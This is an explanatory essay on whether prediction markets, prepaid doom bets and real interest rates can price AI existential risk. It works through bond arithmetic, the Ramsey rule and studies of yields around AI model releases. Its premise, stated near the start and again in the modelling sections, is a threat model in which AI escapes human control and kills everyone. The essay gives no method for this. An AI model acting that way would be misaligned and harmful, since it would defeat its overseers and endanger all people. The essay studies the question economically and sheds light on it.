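# Whether markets and bets can price AI existential risk

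## Why a bet on extinction cannot pay the winner, and bets that pay first

Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. For about two decades, some researchers and writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring this about, most likely by escaping human control and killing everyone. People in the debate call that outcome "doom", and they disagree widely about how likely it is. The economist Bryan Caplan finds the worry fanciful. According to *You can't really bet on doom*, a computer science professor whom the psychologist Paul Bloom met at a festival put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99%.

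Economists like to settle disagreements with bets and markets. Whoever is right gets paid, so careless opinions cost money, and the price at which people stop trading is a usable estimate. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. People have tried to get a price anyway from bets that pay the pessimist first, from long-term interest rates, and from trades or contracts that pay while people are still alive.

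### What a share in extinction is worth

A prediction market sells shares in the answers to a question. On Polymarket, an exchange that uses digital dollars, a trader can turn one dollar into a pair of shares, one YES and one NO. Once the answer is known, the right share normally pays a dollar and the wrong one pays nothing. The two prices therefore add up to a dollar, so if YES trades at $0.60, NO trades at about $0.40. At those prices, someone who gives the event a 70% chance buys YES, because they expect it to pay 70 cents on average, while someone who gives it a 50% chance buys NO. Their orders move the price until neither side expects to profit by buying more, which is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

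That reading assumes that the winner can spend the dollar and that a dollar paid later is worth as much as one paid today. A dollar due in four years is worth less because of interest, impatience and the chance that the winner won't be there to collect it. Reducing its value for these reasons is called discounting. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats a market price as a probability multiplied by a discount factor of at most one, which covers the locked-up stake, the delay in settlement and any remaining risk at the exchange. It attributes a substantial share of the apparent error in long-dated markets to this discount. The discount lowers the price only a little on an ordinary question, but nobody could spend the winnings from a bet on extinction, so the price of that bet doesn't reflect the probability at all.

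In a market on whether humans will go extinct within four years, a YES share pays $1 only once everybody is dead. It is worth nothing to a holder who wants the money for personal use, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. A NO share pays $1 in every future in which the holder is alive to spend it. A four-year government bond also pays in those futures, and extinction would wipe out both, so the holder's opinion about extinction doesn't affect how the two compare. If safe savings earn 4% a year, the NO share is worth the same as a bond that pays $1 in four years, which is 1/1.04⁴, or about $0.855.

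Now suppose YES stands at $0.20. NO costs $0.80 and returns 5.7% a year to anyone who survives. That is more than the bank pays, so people buy NO until it reaches $0.855 and YES has fallen to $0.145. If YES is any lower, NO costs more than a bond that pays the same dollar, and YES is still worthless, so nobody with fresh money gains by buying either. Any quoted "probability" from 0 to about 14.5% can therefore persist, whatever the traders believe. A pair of shares held for four years costs its two owners a total of 14.5 cents in lost interest, and the price only determines how they split it. The band shrinks as the deadline nears, to just under 4% with a year to go.

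The big real-money exchanges have offered no market on human extinction, probably in large part because everyone could simply buy NO, as *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests. Manifold, where people trade a play currency called mana, does have questions such as whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2040. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous user of the discussion forum LessWrong compares the prices there to opinion polls, since YES holders would be dead if they won and NO holders can earn more elsewhere.

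Some exchanges now pay interest on stakes, which narrows the band. Kalshi, an American exchange, pays 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, and Polymarket pays 4% on positions in eligible markets, though both rates can change. If a NO share earns 3.5% and the money could earn 4% elsewhere, its holder gives up only half a percentage point a year. The share is then worth about $0.98, and the band runs from 0 to about 2%. This should help with questions that leave survivors. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that long markets without interest have worse prices, less trading and wider gaps between bids and offers, and *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* welcomed Kalshi's move as a big deal. Interest doesn't solve the problem for extinction. Once the exchange pays the full market rate,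 a NO share is worth a whole dollar, so profit-seekers will push the YES price to zero however likely extinction is.

Some people who don't trade for profit may still buy YES. Someone who wants the world to know that the risk is 30% may buy it as a form of advertising and write off the cost. Prices inside the band then do reflect opinion, weighted by how much each person will spend on being heard. But profit-seekers set a ceiling of 14.5 cents, above which they will sell YES to any buyer and keep the NO share as a high-yield bond. A public-spirited crowd could hold the price at 30 cents only by subsidising those sellers for as long as the sellers had money to put in. Interest on stakes lowers the ceiling, which makes this kind of trade harder.

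### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction cannot collect afterwards, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays now and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world survives. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described this contract on Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance policy", whose seller takes the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine.

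The best-known example is a January 2017 bet between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that doom is close. Under terms Yudkowsky drafted, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted by the US consumer price index, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 00:00 GMT on 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" at that time. He also wins if a particular person deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world, but not if somebody merely built one and let it loose. Suspicions that everyone lives in a simulation, or that a hidden AI is deceiving everyone, do not count. If the price index is retired or becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another. Caplan's heirs can collect, and Yudkowsky's heir must pay if they inherited more than $200 from him. The terms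 include no collateral.

Doubling in thirteen years is a growth rate of about 5.5% a year. Because the $200 rises with prices, this is a real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation.

For the pessimist the sum has one more step. Suppose Yudkowsky values later money at a discount of 2% real a year. Then $200 in thirteen years is worth 200/1.02¹³, or about $155, today. He pays it only if the world survives, so if p is his probability of doom, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $155. That equals the $100 in his pocket when p is about 35%. Above that he gains, and below it he loses. In general the break-even chance of doom is

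p* = 1 − (X/Y)(1 + d)ᵀ

where X is the sum paid now, Y the repayment in constant prices, d the pessimist's yearly discount and T the number of years.

Nobody else took up the offer until 2026. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 to "Greg Colburn", who will repay $500 adjusted for inflation if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. That is a return of roughly 20% a year over less than four years. Colburn is almost certainly Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI who had publicly offered such bets since about 2023, though Caplan's post gives only the name. Caplan admits that the deal is far better for him than the first one, but adds that a believer in doom should see it as worse for Caplan, since AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

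Colbourn had already made a much bigger bet, described in Grilo (2024), *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Vasco Grilo, who used to give mostly to AI safety and now prefers animal welfare, sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he names in January 2028. At the time, Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He compared the bet with investing in global shares, which have returned about 5% a year in real terms. Over the 3.67 years of the contract, that return turns €1 into €1.20. The bet promised €2 for each €1, so it was worth making if he could expect to receive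 at least 60% of the money.

| Bet | Paid now | Due if humans survive (constant prices) | Years | Implied real interest | Break-even chance of doom, 2% discount | Same, 5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | about 3.75 | 20% | 46% | 40% |

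The last two columns show that the probability of doom implied by the bet depends heavily on the discount. Without knowing how Yudkowsky values money in 2017 relative to money in 2030, an outsider cannot tell whether he needed to think doom was 35% likely or only 6% likely to accept the bet.

### A loan with a story attached

In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet was different from any other loan. Nobody would repay a mortgage either if the world ended. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar objection before the bet was made. After Yudkowsky suggested a similar scheme in 2007, Hanson replied that such contracts would only recover ordinary interest rates. When Jones revived the idea five years later, Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion *Betting on bad futures* that Hanson's point now looked "a bit knockdown" to him.

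If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100, his acceptance of the bet doesn't show how likely he thinks doom is. Doom would destroy the savings as surely as it would cancel Yudkowsky's debt, so he need only compare the two in worlds with survivors, where the bet pays more if savings earn less than 5.5% real. Someone who thought doom 80% likely but was going to save the money anyway should also accept. Only an optimist who cuts spending to fund the bet has anything to lose if doom comes. Caplan himself regards the deal as mainly a bet on real interest rates, and says he would have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make the separate argument that interest rates across the economy ought to rise if many people feared extinction.

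Grilo needed about 1.3 times his money back to match the stock market, after allowing for non-payment. Colbourn gave himself a 50% chance of never having to repay, so at a 2% discount rate he could have promised up to 2.15 times the sum without expecting to lose. They settled on two, but any multiple in that range would have suited both men, so the agreed odds do not mark a midpoint between their beliefs.

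The pessimist may also fail to repay the bet, which Jones, writing on Econlib, thought was the hard part. For $1 today, he suggested a repayment of $2 in twelve years if the pessimist could put up collateral and perhaps $4 if not. Those repayments amount to annual returns of 6% and 12%, and the difference is entirely due to the risk of default. Grilo assumed that he would receive 90% of what he was owed. The 10% shortfall is more than 200,000 times larger than the extinction risk he assigned to the same period, so the return he demanded depended a good deal on his trust in Colbourn and hardly at all on his view of AI risk.

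A sincere pessimist is almost by definition a bad debtor. *Betting on bad futures* gives the example of Alice, who expects the world to end by a certain date and spends all her money before then. Bob foresees that she will have nothing left to repay him, so he refuses to lend. One reply is that Alice could still work off the debt afterwards, unless she declares bankruptcy. Collateral would reassure Bob, but it would remove Alice's reason to bet. To be sure of having $200 to repay Caplan in 2030, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017, at 2% real interest. Since he received only $100, he would have had about $55 less to enjoy before the end than if he had refused the bet. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, a commenter made the same argument to Colbourn, saying he would do better to give a sum to PauseAI directly than to lock up twice as much in order to raise it.

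This problem has partial solutions. A house can serve as security while its owner still lives in it. Colbourn meant to keep about half his wealth for the long term anyway, since he gave survival about even odds and expected his risky investments to more than double if humanity survived. But he found security hard to arrange. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, but had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably not hold up in court, and a contract enforced by cryptocurrency software would have tied up far more than the sum at stake.

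Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the same discussion that Colbourn had made a bad bet given his own beliefs, because he could have borrowed €10,000 from a bank and repaid perhaps €15,000 after four years. He said the true market for this bet was the market for four-year personal loans. Colbourn answered that banks had refused him because he had no stable income, whatever his assets, and that the crypto-backed loans available to him cost about 10% a year and might go above 15%. He added that he wanted to show how serious he was and to draw attention to the risk, and that he thought $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. His willingness to pay 21% therefore reflected all of these reasons as well as his belief in doom. Another commenter disliked this mixture of motives, and thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a statement of belief when its real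 return is publicity.

Yudkowsky proposed the bet more or less as a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. So he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, hoping that Caplan's record would work in humanity's favor. He wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". He did concede that readers might infer something from his instinct that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for, but that instinct is far less definite than a 35% estimate.

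### Should sincere pessimists be in debt?

In a postscript to his 2026 announcement, Caplan writes that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. If believers took their view seriously, he writes, "they obviously would so borrow."

Suppose a bank lends for ten years at 8% real interest and the borrower discounts at 2%. By the break-even formula, borrowing is worthwhile only if the chance of doom within the decade exceeds about 43%. Someone who puts it at 30%, which is still alarming, loses by taking the loan. The formula also makes borrowing look better than it is, because it assumes that the hundredth extra dollar spent this year is as enjoyable as the first and that repaying out of a reduced income is no more painful than usual. The retort does have force against the professor, who puts the chance at 99%. Bloom asked him whether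 he saved for retirement or for his children's education, and he avoided the question.

*You can't really bet on doom* collects several reasons why other pessimists don't borrow heavily or spend their savings. They can be right about doom but wrong about the date. Someone who borrows expecting the end by 2030 still has to repay the debt if it comes in 2032, and dies anyway. Pessimists who want to persuade officials or donors also need to look sensible, which is harder after cashing in a pension to pay for a farewell tour. A commenter adds that even at a 95% chance of annihilation, it makes sense to plan for the other 5%, in which people will want their retirement savings. Colbourn similarly refused to damage his reputation by planning to default, although he put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%.

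The same essay concedes to Caplan that people who announce very high probabilities are more convincing when they have visibly thought about what follows for their own lives. But it also points to research showing that a fatal diagnosis changes people's economic behaviour very little, apart from medical bills and some moderate effects on giving, investment and running down savings. If terminally ill patients mostly keep to their old habits, a pension contribution is poor evidence that somebody does not believe in doom.

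## Why expected extinction should raise real interest rates

Caplan thinks people who expect human extinction should borrow. If a large part of the population did so, or just stopped saving, more borrowers would compete for less money and interest rates would rise. Long-term rates might then indicate whether people with money expect extinction, even if none of them bets on it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and later turned it into an academic paper, last updated in 2026. They wanted to know when investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Basil Halperin*, an episode of Benzell and Fradkin's economics podcast, Halperin said that he looks for a real-money market on that question from time to time and finds nothing good with a long horizon.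 Forecasting sites such as Metaculus average their users' guesses, but unlike bond traders, those users lose no money by being careless.

### From one loan to the whole market

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and anyone who survives will earn what they earn now. Someone who borrows $10 at 0% interest repays $10 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, so they repay $5 on average. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when the borrower owes $20 and repays $10 on average. Savers also want their money doubled if they survive, because there is a 50% chance they won't be alive to spend it.

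This is the break-even formula for prepaid bets, solved for the interest rate instead of the chance of extinction. A bet needs only two people who disagree, and a wide range of terms may suit them both, but a bond market has a single rate, which must balance the total amount people want to lend against the total others want to borrow. If most of them feared extinction, that rate would be high.

Expected riches work in the same direction. Someone who thinks AI will soon make them fifty times richer has little reason to save for that future and some reason to borrow against it. The Ramsey rule puts both effects in one line:

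r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and θ is how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time.

The rule gives the interest rate, r, at which a person no longer wants to save more. Saving a dollar means giving up the enjoyment of a dollar now for the enjoyment of 1 + r dollars next year. The saver discounts that later enjoyment for impatience, for the chance of being dead, and for being richer by then, since an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The size of this third discount depends on θ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if θ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if θ is 2. The saver stops wanting to save more when r just makes up for all three discounts. Adding the discounts together is accurate only when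 they are small. A 1% chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate, but a 50% chance takes it from 0% to 100%, as in the example.

The original sources use different notation. The 2023 post includes δ in ρ and writes θ as σ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses σ for 1/θ, so a high σ there means a weak desire to smooth consumption.

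With θ = 1, ρ = 1% and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's benchmark for AI that goes well, gives 31%. In the paper's data from inflation-linked bonds, real rates had never gone above 5%.

Expected extinction raises real interest rates under more assumptions than expected growth does. The 2023 paper discusses two cases in which even very fast growth does not change the rate. In one, people care only about how much they consume compared with others, so growth that lifts everybody equally makes nobody feel richer. In the other, new goods keep an extra dollar as desirable as before. Expected extinction raises the rate in both cases. If households were completely short-sighted, neither expected growth nor expected extinction would affect the rate, unless traders in financial markets looked further ahead. *Do Markets Believe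 in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) also lists newer models in which good news about AI lowers rates.

### What the 2023 model predicted

Chow and colleagues asked what the interest rate would be if investors believed published forecasts about AI. For the timing, they smoothed a 2022 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, based on when computers will match the computing power of the human brain. This gave a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that such AI would be unaligned, meaning its goals clash with human values. That figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund. In the model, unaligned AI kills everyone, and aligned AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year from then on. Until either happens, growth is 1.8% a year. Impatience is 1% and θ is 1, as before.

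Under these assumptions, the real interest rate on a 30-year loan would be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without any prospect of transformative AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

The model therefore overshoots by more than a point before AI enters it. The authors call this a known weakness of such simple models, which leave out, among other things, the money people put aside in case of bad luck. They rely on the gap of about three points between the two modelled rates, and that gap depends mostly on dates:

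| Chance of transformative AI | Points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (the Cotra dates) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

In the last two rows, the yearly chance stays the same after the date given. A 50% chance within five years is about 13% a year, and within ten years about 6.7% a year, so each percentage point of yearly chance adds roughly one point to the rate. With the Cotra dates, the rate still rises by 2.1 points when the calculation includes a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053.

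They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. That seems fair for the bottom rows of the table, provided investors had thought about the question at all. It is less clear for the top row, because half a point is easily lost in the ordinary movement of rates. Halperin acknowledges a similar limit in the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He says growth of 5% a year would be astounding by American standards but hard to detect from interest rates. He treats the method as a gut check on the 30% scenario.

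### How little doom adds

This method is even less useful for estimating existential risk than for estimating when transformative AI will arrive. In the model by Chow and colleagues, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that transformative AI is unaligned goes from 0%, where its arrival is certain to make everyone rich, to 100%, where it is certain to kill everyone.

Suppose AI arrives in year 15. If it is aligned, people in year 30 consume about 67 times as much as today, so with θ = 1 an extra dollar is worth one sixty-seventh as much to them as it is now. If it is unaligned, the dollar is worth nothing. The aligned case therefore gives someone today almost as little reason to buy a 30-year bond as the unaligned case.

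Nearly all of the model's three-point gap comes from the expected AI boom rather than from extinction risk. The model's yearly probabilities imply about a 63% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. It assumes a 15% chance that such AI is unaligned, which puts the chance of extinction at about 9.5%. If investors believed in that risk but expected no AI boom, the 30-year rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

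The same arithmetic works for any forecast of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would alarm most people, but it adds only about one point to the ten-year rate. Spread over thirty years, the same 10% adds about 0.35 points to the 30-year rate. A 50% chance adds about 7 points to the ten-year rate or, spread over thirty years, about 2.3 points to the 30-year rate. Only beliefs like those of Bloom's professor would have an unmistakable effect on rates. If investors in general put the chance of extinction within ten years at 99%, they would want a return of about 58% a year.

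During 2022 the American 30-year real rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. If investors suddenly learned of a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years, the rate would rise by the same two percentage points. Because the rate moves this far for other reasons, nobody can tell from it whether investors put the chance of extinction by mid-century at zero or at 10%.

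### Does expected growth raise rates?

The argument so far is theoretical, and economists had good reason to doubt its claim that faster growth raises real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies had found only a modest link between the two, or even a negative one.

In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues blame the way those studies measured real rates. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers have to subtract expected inflation from the yield to get the real rate, and they usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected them to rise 2.7% over the next. Using past inflation would have put the real rate one percentage point too low. Short-term rates cause a different problem, because when a central bank raises them to cool the economy, high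 rates coincide with low growth, the reverse of the long-run pattern.

The paper uses two other measures of the real rate. The first is the yield on inflation-linked bonds, which gives the real rate almost directly because the bonds' payments rise with prices. These bonds have existed for only a few decades and in few countries, so the second measure uses a larger sample. It subtracts professional inflation forecasts, taken from surveys covering 89 countries, from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. The paper adjusts both measures for the risk that a government defaults. It compares them with forecasts of growth over the next ten years, first directly and then by looking at how rates and forecasts changed together. The coefficients below are the number of percentage points by which the real rate is higher for each extra point of expected growth. Each range covers separate estimates for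 total output and for consumption. R² is the share of the variation in rates that expected growth accounts for.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: coefficient | R² | Bonds minus forecast inflation: coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.23–0.42 | 0.01 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.01–0.02 |
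| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.04–0.08 |

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The exception is significant at 10%. The authors dropped survey periods with unusually large jumps in rates or expected growth, but report that the signs stay the same when those periods are included. This is decent evidence that the link exists. The R² values give much weaker support for inferring beliefs from rates, because expected growth explains at most a tenth of the movement in rates, and often only a hundredth.

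If the Ramsey rule is right, these coefficients are estimates of θ. The reported average for the comparisons of changes is 0.53, about half the value in the model. A jump in growth from 2% to 30% would then add about 15 percentage points to the rate instead of 28, which would still be unmistakable. With a lower θ, a dollar also keeps more of its value in a rich future, so aligned AI raises the rate less and extinction risk accounts for a larger share of the effect. But these estimates extrapolate from ordinary booms and slumps to growth that no country in the sample has expected.

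As a second check, the paper compares real rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. High real rates tended to come before decades of faster growth. On that pattern, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's −0.2% pointed to 0.7%. The paper warns against taking these figures seriously. The ten-year periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the graphs contain far fewer independent observations than dots.

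It is harder to show that growth expectations cause the higher rates. The 2023 paper outlined a test using announcements of new patents, which shift expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, but that part was unfinished. Andrews and Farboodi describe the result in the 2026 version as a positive correlation.

### Do people who expect to die save less?

Nobody has a reliable record of how existential risk has varied over the years, so nobody can compare it with interest rates. Chow and colleagues instead look at evidence from people who learn that they will live longer or die sooner.

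When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, Baranov and Kohler (2018) found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. In an experiment there by Ciancio and colleagues (2020), people who were too pessimistic about how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock if they were given accurate information. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied carriers of the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, and found that those who learned they were carriers earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. An American survey also found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, after controlling for their attitude to risk, cognitive ability and social background.

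These results support the first step of the argument, that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They seem to conflict somewhat with the research mentioned earlier, in which a fatal diagnosis changed economic behaviour very little. Age may explain part of the difference. A college degree pays off over forty years, and a young person can still decide against it, while many terminally ill patients made their big financial decisions long ago. The results also concern education and livestock, so they are only indirect evidence about the bond market.

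In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that people who expect to die have no reason to save if they don't care about leaving an inheritance. But a parent with a fatal illness may save more for the children's sake. Extinction would kill the children too, so a given chance of it should reduce saving at least as much as the same chance that only the parent dies. However, learning that one carries a deadly gene is much more concrete than reading a forecast about AI, and none of these studies shows how people respond to a forecast.

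The Cold War looks like a better test, because the danger was shared and in the news for decades. But the two accounts of the evidence contradict each other. The 2023 post reports that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The paper, ten months later, reports that greater fear of nuclear war was associated with a higher savings rate, both in a 1990 survey of 431 Americans and over time in the United States. It then cites a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s in which those with more fear of nuclear war saved less.

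The post is probably right about the survey. Russett and Slemrod published it in 1993 as *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, which means that less fear went with more saving. The research over time partly used the Doomsday Clock, on which scientists symbolically show the danger as minutes to midnight. More minutes mean less danger, so a positive correlation between minutes and saving would also mean that people save less when fear is higher. Even if the direction is settled, the paper calls these correlations tentative.

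### Disasters that leave survivors

Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction because many people would probably survive it. Survivors would be poor and would value their savings highly, so people who fear such a disaster may save more, which pushes interest rates down.

A disaster that people survive can lower interest rates by as much as the risk of extinction raises them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everyone's consumption halves, and θ = 1. An extra dollar is worth twice as much after the disaster, so the average worth of a dollar next year is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 times what it would otherwise be, and savers will accept about one percentage point less interest. If the 1% is instead a chance of extinction, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, and savers want about one point more. With θ = 2, the survivable disaster lowers the rate by about three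 points, while extinction still raises it by one. These figures assume that the bond pays out after the survivable disaster, a condition Andrews and Farboodi also attach to the effect.

Milder uncertainty has a milder version of the same effect. If growth varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way (strictly, if its logarithm does), the Ramsey rule gains a term:

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²Var

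where Var is the variance of growth, a measure of how widely it may swing. AI that might make people much richer or cost them their livelihoods raises both g and Var, and the rate can go either way.

An investor with θ = 1 who considers extinction and a halving of consumption equally likely would require the same interest rate as one who expects neither. Existential risk also includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its fate. If people in such a future were poor and could still spend their savings, fear of that future would lower interest rates today.

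## Whether bond prices carry the market's view of extinction

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument. The US ten-year real rate averaged 1.29% in January 2023 and 2.78% in October 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. On 2 December it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year real rate averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

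The 30-year rate has risen by about 1.5 points. That is half the rise the 2023 model predicted if investors believed the Cotra dates, and it roughly matches a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2043. If investors expected no AI boom and feared only extinction, they would have had to raise their estimate of the chance of extinction within thirty years from zero to about 36% to produce this rise.

The timing doesn't obviously fit either explanation. In FRED's data, the ten-year rate rose to 2.41% by October 2023 and fell back to 1.62% by September 2024, although AI kept improving throughout. The rate was still only 2.18% in June 2026, then rose 0.6 percentage points in four months.

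### What else pushed rates up

Investors had plenty of ordinary reasons to sell bonds in 2026. Tipswatch attributes most of the year's rise in yields to an inflation shock. Such a shock raises real rates mainly because investors expect the central bank to respond. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Rises Above 5% as Oil Prices Advance* (2026) describes investors in November weighing inflation, higher oil prices and further rate increases by the Federal Reserve.

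In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues that American data on saving and investment point "overwhelmingly" to government borrowing as the cause of higher yields. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, gives some of the blame to technology companies, which borrow to build data centres and compete with the government for lenders' money, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*.

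AMRO, an economic research organisation in Asia, measured that competition using 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that real yields rose about 0.031 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. If all those moves had lasted, they would add up to about 0.4 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, since investors often anticipate big deals. AI construction can therefore raise interest rates even if nobody fears extinction.

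Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through its effect on expected growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They rank inflation and deficits as larger causes. The ten-year yield, not adjusted for inflation, rose from about 4.3% early in the year to above 5.3% in October, according to Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026). A fifth of that rise is about 0.2 percentage points, less than the 2023 model adds for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

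Bond yields reacted differently to two AI sell-offs, and two episodes are too few to settle much about whether AI has been keeping yields high. In mid-October the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points in a day despite high inflation figures, which Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed to an AI scare. In early November AI shares sold off again over tighter rules for data centres, but yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that AI had not been holding them up.

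### Bond prices around new AI models

A more systematic approach is to measure how bond yields moved around many dates when investors learned something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi did this with releases of major AI models. The July 2025 version of their paper, the first, covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

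This is the reverse of what the Ramsey rule leads one to expect if better AI makes either riches or extinction more likely.

Many other things moved bonds in those years, so the study compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value is 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.132 for a window of 30. A second test keeps the release dates but shifts the yields backwards and forwards in time, which gives p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same two windows. The evidence is fairly good for the short window and weak for the long one.

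The result is stronger when the study separates releases by how forecasts changed around them. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where the corrected p-value for the short window is 0.007, compared with 0.976 for the second. Yields did not rise around the second group, possibly because even those releases were mildly good news about AI progress. On average, they raised the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 by half a percentage point, compared with 1.3 points for the first group.

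The result holds if any single release is dropped, which matters because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. However, omitting some combinations of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price also showed little systematic response to the releases. This is odd because Nvidia supplies chips to several of these companies, so its shareholders seem likely to have noticed if the releases told investors something important about AI.

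### Why doom and bliss look the same

Andrews and Farboodi also show why a bond can't distinguish extinction from limitless abundance. After extinction, the dollar it promises is worth nothing. In a world where everybody already has everything they want, that dollar is worth nothing either, because nobody needs it. If q is the chance that one of these has happened by the time the bond pays, then

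price today = (1 − q) × m

where m is the average value today of the promised dollar in all other futures. Extinction and abundance enter only through their total, q.

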